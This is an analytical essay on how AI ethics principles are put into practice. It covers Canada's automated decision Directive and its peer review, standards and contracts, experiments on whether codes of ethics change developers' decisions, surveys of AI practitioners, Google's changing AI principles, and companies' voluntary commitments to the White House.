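The Directive is much more specific about release than the other two documents. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends setting aside one to three months for the expert review. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and work. They first check the Impact Assessment against the evidence. If they find discrepancies that call for an update, they should wait until the department has dealt with them before continuing. This check matters for the allowance software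 because a mistake in the questionnaire could have put it at the wrong level.

The reviewers divide their findings into minor and major issues. A major issue "often requires substantial changes" before launch, but the guide doesn't give the reviewers a veto. The Assistant Deputy Minister considers the report and the department's response, and at level III the deputy head approves the launch. These officials can still go ahead if the software has recommended refusing 7 per cent of eligible people when the limit was 5 per cent. But the limit makes that harder to do quietly, particularly if the reviewers mention it in the published report.

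The Directive allows paid reviewers, but the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. It advises departments to pay a fair fee, document it, and pay the reviewer's institution where possible. A consultant who hopes for more government work may still hesitate to recommend stopping a project.

After launch, the team needs a repeatable test. Each month, officers who cannot see the software's recommendations could reassess randomly chosen applications until they have found 200 eligible people. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the software will have wrongly recommended refusing about 10 of them. If the team investigates whenever it finds 16 or more such errors, it will raise a false alarm in roughly one month in twenty. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, the team will have about an 86 per cent chance of noticing each month.

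The same test is much weaker for small groups. If only 40 of the 200 people have a mental illness, a doubling of their error rate means four wrong recommendations instead of two, which could easily be chance. The team could either combine several months of results, while the software goes on making the mistakes, or sample more applications from that group, which takes more of the officers' time.

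The OECD's description of a system's life includes retirement, which can come at any point during operation. But a department can switch the software off only if its officers can still handle the applications. If it has moved half of those officers to other work, switching the software off would delay every applicant by months. For systems at levels III and IV, the peer review guide lists contingency plans among the documents reviewers should see. A good plan would state how many applications the remaining staff could process by hand each week.

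### Standards, documentation and contracts

The company's engineers will probably never read the Principles, and are more likely to come across their content in a procedure, a form or a contract clause.

The procedures come from management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct faults. Independent auditors can certify that the organisation does so, and a public body can ask bidders for the certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not the quality of a product. An auditor would look for a procedure for setting and reviewing pass marks, but might accept a limit of 15 per cent as readily as one of 5 per cent.

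The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For the allowance software, mapping would produce the specification and measuring would produce the test results. Managing includes the decision to launch, change or stop, and governing covers the named owners and the rules they follow. Canada's peer review guide calls for risk management based on recognised federal or international frameworks, so a department could use documents like this one to help it comply with the Directive.

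Documentation brings the requirements into daily work more directly. A *model card* briefly describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, ideally with results for each group of people it affects. A *datasheet* does something similar for a dataset. Canadian reviewers should also receive details of the other models the developers considered, how they tuned the chosen one, how well it performs and how they tested it for bias. Engineers who know they must list the alternatives have a reason to try some, and the reviewer can ask why if the scorecard was not among them.

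Many company reports under the Hiroshima process were long but gave no error rates. A model card for the allowance software would need to give the error rate for each group, the date of the test and the version of the model. Otherwise nobody could compare it with the next model card.

Under the peer review guide, departments should also disclose and describe any use of generative AI in designing and developing a system. If a coding agent wrote the code that selects reasons for refusal letters, reviewers would then know to examine it closely. Disclosure doesn't establish that the code is right. The reversal test described above would work equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the code, and it becomes more important when nobody on the team has read every line. Written specifications probably matter more too, because an agent told to "make it fair" has to pick a meaning, and the team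 might not notice which one it picked.

The Directive's duties reach a private supplier mainly through contracts. The department cannot explain a refusal, test for bias or commission a review if the supplier withholds the necessary information. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system for purposes such as audits, investigations and court cases, and to let outside experts examine it. The company will therefore have to agree to these terms before it can sell to the department.

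Suppliers may resist the department's terms. The Secretariat's guide to the questionnaire warns that licences and trade secrets can restrict a department's ability to test a system, and advises consulting lawyers before buying one. A small company seeking its first federal customer will probably accept the terms, but a large one that sells the same product to thousands of customers may refuse to change its standard licence. The department then has to find another supplier or seek an exception.

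The Canadian government also screens suppliers in advance through its AI Source List, which lets departments buy more quickly from companies that have qualified. According to the OECD's policy database, applicants had to convince an interdisciplinary panel that they were competent in AI ethics, and an early version of the list had 73 suppliers. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* now names almost 250, which can compete for contracts worth up to 1 million, 4 million or 37.5 million Canadian dollars, depending on their band. CanadaBuys' *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List* announced a new round, which again set mandatory criteria and closed on 30 September 2026.

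Suppliers on the list can also pledge to ask their federal clients for the results of the Impact Assessment, so they can take suitable precautions. This would help, because an engineer who doesn't know that a system is at level III may not design it for a human final decision. But the pledge is not legally binding, and the government does not consider it when awarding contracts. Just over a quarter of the listed suppliers have made it, including Microsoft, IBM and Palantir.

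The European agency could likewise use its contract to require the company to complete the Assessment List, supply evidence for its answers and meet the 5 per cent limit. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI intended the List for systems that an organisation buys as well as those it develops. A false answer or a failed test would breach the contract, even though the Guidelines are voluntary. The company would already have much of the evidence from its Canadian review, so the extra cost might be fairly small.

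In both countries, the contract would normally give these rights to the public body. A refused applicant could not enforce the 5 per cent limit and would depend on the department or agency to notice the breach and act on it.

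## Experiments on whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions

Handing engineers a code of ethics would be much cheaper than writing requirements into forms and contracts, but it is useful only if the code leads them to better decisions. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which developers see a code, so that any difference between the groups comes from the code or from chance. Few such experiments exist, and none appears to have used the Principles, the Guidelines or the Directive. The best-known one used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing.

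### The ACM code experiment

In 2018 the ACM updated its code of ethics for the first time since 1992. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it affects them in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

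The participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half of them (29 students and 49 professionals) learnt that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version and could open the full text in another tab. The others (34 students and 56 professionals) learnt only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everybody then judged the same 11 situations in random order, choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

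Seven of the situations came from questions developers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students. McNamara and colleagues preferred situations on which nine graduate students had disagreed in a trial, because developers don't need a code when the answer is obvious.

Two situations resembled well-known scandals. In one, the developer can either copy data onto a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. An engineer at Waymo, the self-driving car company, had taken code home before leaving to work for Uber, and the two companies settled the resulting lawsuit for $245 million. In the other situation, the developer can write software that evades a test. Volkswagen had done this with diesel cars that polluted less when they detected an inspection.

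| Participants who chose to | Students with the code | Students without it | Professionals with the code | Professionals without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data onto a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |

Two in five professionals were willing to write the cheating software. The share was slightly higher among those who had seen the code of ethics (43 per cent) than among those who had not (38 per cent).

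For each situation, McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They analysed students and professionals separately. With so many tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance, so they also applied a correction that raises the threshold for significance. They found no significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. The website's logs showed that two students in the code group had hardly looked at the material, but excluding them did not change the results. The researchers did not track whether the professionals read the material.

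### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, overstates the paper's finding. McNamara and colleagues found no evidence of an influence and warned that a larger sample might yield significant results.

Suppose half the professionals without the code would choose the more ethical action in some situation. By a rough calculation, the code would have to raise that share to about 76 per cent for a single test to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Among the students, who were fewer, the share would have to reach about 83 per cent. With the correction for multiple tests, the share among professionals would have to reach about 84 per cent if the code affected only one of the 11 situations.

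Few people would expect a page of text to do that. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent would be worthwhile for a document that costs almost nothing to hand out, but the experiment had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting such a rise among the professionals, even before the correction. Detecting it reliably would take almost 390 people in each group. For the cheating software, the professionals' answers are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise.

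The data could probably have supported a more sensitive test. If the code made people slightly more careful in every situation, counting each person's ethical choices across all 11 would detect this better than testing each situation separately. With 105 professionals, the smallest average shift this count could detect would be about 8 percentage points if each person's answers were unrelated. In practice it would be larger, because people who are scrupulous about one thing are often scrupulous about others.

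The comparison also made any effect of the code harder to detect, because the control group had just read about strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether the ACM's wording adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, not whether mentioning ethics matters at all. 39 of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, so its content may not have been new to some of the control group.

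The result still counts against the view that a code greatly changes developers' decisions, because an effect large enough to stop most of those 42 professionals from writing the cheating software would probably have been visible.

### Reading a code and working under one

An experiment that asks developers what they privately think is right cannot detect whether a code of ethics changes their work in other ways. A code might matter most in a situation that a questionnaire leaves out, when a manager orders the cheating software and the developer needs a reason to refuse that doesn't sound like a personal scruple. A company can also have reviewers check designs against the code, or consider breaches when deciding promotions.

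Volkswagen's case supports this distinction. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers there raised objections to the software with management but did not go to the authorities. The engineers apparently recognised the ethical problem without being prompted by a questionnaire. They lacked a safe way to act on it, and an unenforced code would hardly have provided one.

Ordinary work can also weaken a code's effect. The participants had no deadline and had read the code minutes before they answered, whereas an employee may have last seen it on the day they joined. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who develop software, 14 of the 22 respondents who prioritised release deadlines said this interfered with ethical considerations. The experiment could therefore have overestimated the effect of a code that a company publishes and forgets. If the company builds the code into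 reviews, the effect could be larger than the experiment suggests.

Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. The ACM code also differs from the three documents of 2019 in that it addresses individual professionals about computing in general, so a null result is little evidence about the effect of requiring a department to publish an Impact Assessment. It is more relevant to the Guidelines, to the extent that anyone hopes developers will read and follow them.

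### Developers in design workshops

Christina Cociancig, Hendrik Heuer and Andreas Breiter reached a more encouraging conclusion. They observed AI developers designing prototypes for hypothetical uses in workshops, and found "a strong influence of ethics on design decisions". The developers adapted their designs with technical measures that benefited users and other people affected. The Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Germany summarises the study in *AI Ethics Unwrapped* (2025).

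The study used *value sensitive design*, a method in which designers identify the people a technology affects, investigate what those people need and value, and translate those needs and values into technical features. CAIS's *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026) discusses a later literature review by Cociancig and Heuer and reports that many projects that say they use the method do not carry out all three parts together. An ordinary company under pressure is unlikely to be more thorough than researchers who chose the method.

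The workshop setting probably explains part of the result, because a design workshop gives people time to think about users and encourages them to protect those users. The researchers also used published guidelines to categorise the principles they observed, and a design can match a guideline even if its developer has never read one.

The fact that the task was invented probably explains more. A group designing a hiring tool might decide that the software should only make suggestions and leave every decision to a recruiter. Workshop participants can agree to that in a minute and feel good about it, but in a company somebody has to tell the customer that the product will save half as much staff time as the sales team promised.

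But neither explanation accounts for the technical measures. A developer who had no idea how to protect privacy could not produce a workable measure on request, however strong the hint. The workshops are therefore reasonable evidence that developers can turn ethical concerns into features when they have time and permission, but weak evidence that guidelines make them do it. Cociancig (2025), whose dissertation *AI ethics unwrapped* includes the study, concludes more cautiously that developers engage with ethical values in "context-specific ways" that depend on their own motivations and on users' interests.

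The two studies also measured different things, because McNamara and colleagues gave participants two fixed actions to choose from, while the workshop participants could come up with a third. Finding such alternatives may be much of the ethical work in engineering.

### Reminders and technical guidance

A more realistic experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), tested finished algorithms. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most were on a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew.

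The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. One group received representative training data, and the other three received data with a realistic flaw in how people had been selected. Of those three, one got no help, one got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain-language paper on how to correct the flaw. *Biased Programmers?*, the plan Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, describes the flaw as a bias against women.

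The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic. A reminder that only reduces the scatter of the errors does not change their average. For example, one program's predictions for women might range from 40 points too low to 20 points too high, while another's range from 20 points too low to exactly right. The second program is more accurate, but if the errors are evenly spread, both underestimate women by 10 points on average.

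Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their programs, though they may have been better engineers to begin with. Most did not follow the paper's advice, and the programs from this group were worse than those from engineers who got only the reminder. This was despite the researchers judging every program on a representative population, so correcting the flaw would have improved a program's results. Engineers have less reason to correct it at a company whose customers look only at overall accuracy.

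Better data reduced bias the most. A third of its benefit came from engineers with good data working harder and responding more to rewards. On this evidence, the Directive's requirement to validate data could improve fairness more than a well-written paragraph about fairness would, provided that departments check their data.

### Notices, training and vivid stories

Newer experiments mostly test help that arrives while the developer is working. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, built a tool that notifies data scientists about problems such as missing data or differences in performance between demographic groups. In their experiment, 51 data scientists built models for loan decisions and received notifications throughout the work, only at the end, or not at all. In *Eliciting fairness via micro-ethics embedded interfaces for machine learning workflows*,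 34 people spent ten minutes building a model from mortgage data. Some of them saw a notice whenever they selected an attribute such as race or gender, and charts explaining the finished model. This significantly changed which attributes they included, though leaving out race only partly solves the problem if postcodes remain. Both experiments averaged 17 people per group, enough to detect only very large effects.

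*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) tested group discussions in which AI agents played roles. Participants' awareness of ethical issues rose by 1.43 standard deviations and their reasoning about consequences by 1.28, both very large gains. But these figures compare the same people before and after the session, and people who have just discussed ethics know which answers are expected on the second questionnaire. Like the workshops, training courses tend to use invented cases. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a framework for researchers and engineers, has them trace the problems in a fictional system to particular design decisions and choose measures to fix them. This at least gives them practice in applying principles to design, which they would not get from reading a code.

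McNamara and colleagues saw news stories as a possible alternative to codes. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but students who remember a scandal may already care more about ethics, so the news story may not have caused the difference.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), compared two kinds of stories about the harm an AI system might cause. To reach practitioners with little interest in responsible AI, they advertised the study as one about evaluating machine learning. Twenty-nine people each completed two parts of a Microsoft impact-assessment form about a project of their own. They did the first part without help. For the second, some read ordinary AI-generated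 stories about possible harm from their system, and others read stories that the researchers' software had made more concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these, a maintenance system delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee is eventually trapped for hours.

| Average on the second part | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
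| Time spent | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Nahar and colleagues' introduction describes the difference in time as tenfold, but that can only refer to the increase from the first part to the second. On the second part, people with vivid stories spent twice as long as people with the other kind. They spent some of that time thinking aloud about the stories with a researcher present, which people don't do at work. The gain in new categories is more impressive, because the two kinds of story were about equally long and only the vivid ones led people much beyond the harms they had already listed.

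The vivid stories were slightly less relevant, and some were too dramatic to be believable. Teams that discuss dramatic but unlikely accidents may have less time for more probable ones. To check whether identifying harms had led participants to act on them, the researchers wrote to 25 of them two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or adding expert checks on data quality. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little beyond intentions. Nahar and colleagues rightly draw no statistical conclusion from nine replies, and people who had changed something were probably the most willing to answer.

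## What companies did with their AI principles

A short experiment can't show what developers do in their everyday work. Surveys and interviews give better evidence, but they depend on what people choose to tell researchers.

### What people in AI jobs know and report doing

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of these, 307 had experience developing AI. They included developers, managers, testers, security staff, researchers and requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do.

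More than three-quarters of the 307 respondents were at least somewhat familiar with each of the nine principles in the survey, from democracy and the rule of law (76 per cent) to privacy (92 per cent). Fewer knew government initiatives such as the AI Act, with about 60 per cent at least somewhat familiar with each. Sixty-eight per cent said they "always" or "often" considered ethical principles in their work.

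Developers and managers gave less impressive answers about particular actions. To address bias, 60 per cent of developers said they evaluated the model's results, 49 per cent said they used diverse training data and 44 per cent said they carried out regular audits and testing. Four in ten therefore did not claim to take even the basic step of looking at the results. Among managers, 60 per cent said their company had ethics guidelines, but only 52 per cent said it regularly audited its systems against them. Nearly two-thirds of the developers who answered said their company assessed risks and impacts, but they described very different things, from security checks on all software to "peer reviews".

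Managers knew the principles best. Security staff and testers knew them least, except for privacy, yet about 92 per cent of each group reported considering at least some principles occasionally, slightly more than managers did. Both groups were tiny, and a security engineer who thinks only about encryption could truthfully give that answer. Requirements analysts had the lowest figure, 75 per cent. Almost a quarter of them rarely or never included ethical principles in requirements documents, and three in ten thought that such requirements hindered a project. This matters because developers are unlikely to get time for work that isn't written down as a requirement.

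North Americans were more familiar than others with most of the government initiatives, but Europeans were the most familiar with the AI Act. Europeans were the least familiar with every principle except privacy, though this difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Managers in North America were the most likely to report an ethics committee (57 per cent), and those in Europe the most likely to report guidelines (64 per cent). Of managers outside both regions, 87 per cent reported regular audits. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that companies outside North America and Europe audit more.

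Baldwin and colleagues also found that people who knew more government initiatives considered ethics more often. Each additional point of familiarity, on a five-point scale, went with an increase of about a third of a point in frequency. They conclude that knowledge of the initiatives "drives ethical practice", but a one-time survey cannot establish that. A developer whose employer reviews every release may both consider ethics and know about the AI Act because of those reviews. People who like to appear conscientious would also rate themselves highly on both questions.

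Another of their results suggests that how often people consider the principles depends more on their job than on their knowledge of them. Differences between roles accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in how well people knew the principles, but 16 per cent of the variation in how often they considered them. One manager wrote that the company mainly builds what clients require and "cannot control the end usage", which more knowledge of the principles would not change.

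Senior managers may not know how their staff use AI either. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the company Acteon interviewed leaders in ethics, AI and technology about their employees' use of generative AI. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), they found that an organisation can have a gap between its principles and its conduct without seeing it. Cambridge Network's *New research* reports that some leaders admitted they had no clear way to verify how people used AI, and some described workplaces where adopting it seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. Many thought their organisations put too little emphasis on training staff to question what the software produced.

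The researchers identified three tensions in the interviews and advise organisations to balance them rather than try to solve them. Companies want to encourage the use of AI but also control it. They approve tools centrally but hold individuals accountable for what they do with them. They also want efficiency without damaging their culture. An employee who has to summarise 40 contracts by Friday faces this last tension, since checking the summaries would use up much of the time the tool saved.

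These interviews mainly concern companies that use AI rather than build it, and leaders who agree to discuss ethics are probably not typical. But the problem of visibility is consistent with figures in *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026), which reports that 75 per cent of organisations have policies on using AI but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

### Ethics staff without authority

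A company can publish principles, hire people to apply them and still change very little. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens, drawing on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. It uses the term *decoupling*, from the sociology of organisations, for a formal policy that has little connection with daily practice or with results.

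Suppose a company plans to release a dictation app on 1 June. In mid-May an ethics researcher discovers that it misunderstands older people twice as often as younger ones. Recording more older speakers and retraining the model would take six weeks. The product manager, not the researcher, has the power to postpone the launch and controls the money for new recordings, but the company judges product managers by launch dates and numbers of users. The researcher can only try to persuade the manager, and the outcome depends largely on how well they get on.

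The interviewees said product teams often consulted them late, sometimes after training the model. Engineers who received tools for comparing error rates between groups asked what threshold they had to meet, and often there was no clear answer. One intern had to find evidence that leaving a harmful practice alone would lose a platform more money than restricting it, but he never saw anyone produce any. His team had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like these broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

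Pressing ethical concerns could also damage a career. One man left his company because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to ethics work.

Most colleagues were friendly and many wanted to help. The mechanism therefore doesn't require anyone to be cynical, unlike the usual charge of ethics washing. A product manager with a fixed deadline may release the same app whether or not they are sincere.

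Ethics staff did sometimes succeed, especially when a team consulted them while it was still designing the product. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers "make a better product" instead. This pitch would probably work for the dictation app, because older people are customers too, but it is less likely to work when the harmful feature is profitable.

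Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who did talk may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually free to speak because they had left their jobs. But the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip-making and research. It found that the engineers recognised the risks and could name safeguards they wanted, but lacked the authority and incentives to introduce them. These engineers were building the systems themselves, so the problem is evidently not limited to specialists whom product teams regard as outsiders.

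*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by Ali and colleagues based on their interviews, suggested that regulation could give leaders a reason to take ethics seriously and could protect staff who raise problems. Regulation has increased since then, but the Manchester engineers in the newer study listed tick-box compliance among the obstacles. That study's researchers call the result "compliance theatre" and want regulators to check whether safeguards work in practice as well as whether the documents exist.

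The jobs have changed too. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported cuts at two of the largest employers. *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* (Donig) found that ethics-focused roles fell from 58 per cent of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8 per cent in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance came to dominate. These are shares, so the number of ethics jobs would hardly have changed if the whole field had grown sevenfold. A compliance officer who can cite a possible fine has an argument that the dictation researcher lacked, but may have no reason to look for errors in dictation if the law does not cover them.

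### What Google's principles stopped

Principles alone seldom give an engineer the power to stop a product, but a company's leaders have that power and can commit to using it. Google's leaders did so in June 2018, after a dispute over Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the US military. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the project in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

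Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", or for purposes that went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and other areas. The company called its principles "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but also said it was willing to adapt its approach.

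The week before Google released its AI principles, it announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, according to SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). This timing makes it unlikely that the principles ended the contract. The protests better explain both the decision not to renew and the decision to adopt principles.

That October, Google decided not to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google as saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required certifications it did not have. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* adds that Google would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several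 suppliers. The principles may well have contributed to the decision, but Google had little to lose by citing them because it could not qualify for the whole contract.

Better evidence comes from 2020, when Google refused a financial company's request for AI that would help it decide whom to lend money to. Google expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee then told sales staff to decline all deals on creditworthiness until researchers had made more progress against unfair bias. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report published by Euronews, describes this case. It also describes how Google's company-wide panel held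 back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures express feelings differently.

Neither case involved weapons or any other application on Google's list of those it would not pursue. The committees acted on broader concerns, such as unfair bias. This suggests that a committee can stop a product without a precise prohibition, and that the committees mattered at least as much as the text of the principles.

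### Other reviews that changed a product

The Reuters report includes two similar cases at other companies, one of them at Microsoft. Microsoft had developed software that could imitate a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people with impaired speech, but it could also make it easier to fake a politician's voice. Microsoft's panel for sensitive uses debated the product for more than two years. The company fully released it in February 2021, but it verifies that the person whose voice it copies has consented, and trained staff must approve each purchase. The review thus delayed the release and changed how the product works for customers.

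Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM for facial recognition that would detect fevers and face coverings. The company's ethics board declined because people could do the checks without storing photographs in a database.

All four accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who would naturally choose examples that reflect well on them. Nobody reported how many risky proposals the same panels approved. Even so, Google's decision to give up a market worth billions is hard to dismiss as mere publicity, particularly since the company had not publicised it at the time.

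These panels had senior members, could refuse a project outright, and reviewed it before the company had signed a contract or announced a launch date. Ali and colleagues' interviewees lacked these advantages. Refusing a new client loses some hoped-for revenue, but much less than cancelling a finished product in the week of its launch, when whoever cancels it also has to face the colleagues who built it.

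Civil liberties campaigners objected that a company should not make decisions with such broad consequences on its own. Their objection also applies to how long those decisions last, because a panel can later accept a deal it once declined.

### How easily Google changed its list

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section on applications it would not pursue from its AI principles. This was a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). When Love, Solon and Alba asked for comment, a spokesperson sent them a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI (*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The post did not highlight the removal (Bicheno, 2025).

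The new version, which Quartz compared with the old one, promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep AI consistent with what users want, the company's responsibility to society, and generally accepted norms of human rights and international law. A contract for targeting software would have clearly conflicted with the old text, but whether it conflicts with the new one depends on what "appropriate" means. Management made the change by publishing a new web page and didn't need the agreement of any regulator or customer.

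In May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Collins (2026) reported in June, in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, that a Google director had left over the company's military contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, in October for the same reason. Google (2026) says its AI Principles continue to guide its work.

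The 2018 text did not clearly forbid such an agreement, so Google may not have had to delete the list before signing. The text excluded technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and a general-purpose model on a classified network might mostly summarise reports. The original principles also expressly allowed other military work. But the deletion removed a public sentence that employees could quote against their managers when a particular use came close to what the list excluded.

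Without the sentence, staff could still protest, as they had in 2018, when there were no principles to quote. Protest worked then, but has apparently not ended a contract in 2026. The wording of the principles is only one possible explanation for the difference, because the company's dependence on its staff, the money at stake and the government's attitude may all have changed too.

### Promises to the White House

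Abandoning a promise to a government is more awkward for a company than quietly editing its own AI principles. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make the same eight commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. The White House set up no procedure for checking whether they kept these promises.

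In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for evidence in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76 per cent). The whole team discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague or did not suit a particular company.

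The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest at 13 per cent, but it had only five months to publish anything.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learnt numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes average 17.) Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and some signatories hardly develop models. Still, only Anthropic disclosed that it has a programme to detect theft by insiders, which a company can do without explaining how the programme works.

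The average for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses was 34 per cent. This is harder to excuse, because a reward will attract few reports unless people know about it.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
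| Test for all the kinds of risk the White House listed | 2 |
| Empower teams responsible for trust and safety | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company kept the promise that also helps to sell a product. Hardly any showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection received the point for this promise, but OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, did not. Of all the promises, this one most closely matches what the ethics staff in the Stanford interviews lacked.

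The companies' average score of 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images is inflated, because half of them made no models that produce either and received full marks automatically. Leaving out those 32 automatic points would lower the overall average to about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues were also generous where the wording was vague. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

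The scores measure what companies disclosed, although only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything. A careful but secretive company could therefore score badly, and, as with the reports under the Hiroshima process, a company that writes well about its safety work could score better than it deserves. The results describe the end of 2024, before any of today's leading models existed.

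Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role, so that a firm without its own models does not promise to protect them. Companies could publish a report after six months on what they had done about each commitment.

### Did the promises cause any of this?

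A company could score well without changing its behaviour. The automated part of the researchers' search went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so some points may reflect things they were already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, being careful made companies more likely to sign, rather than the other way round.

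The law was changing at the same time. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. A company that started documenting its models that winter could have been keeping its promise, preparing for regulation or answering customers' questions. Asking its managers might not settle the question, because they may not know which reason was decisive, and keeping a promise is the most flattering one to give. The credit-scoring case is also hard to interpret, because laws against discrimination in lending existed long before Google's principles, and the company's committee could have had both in mind.

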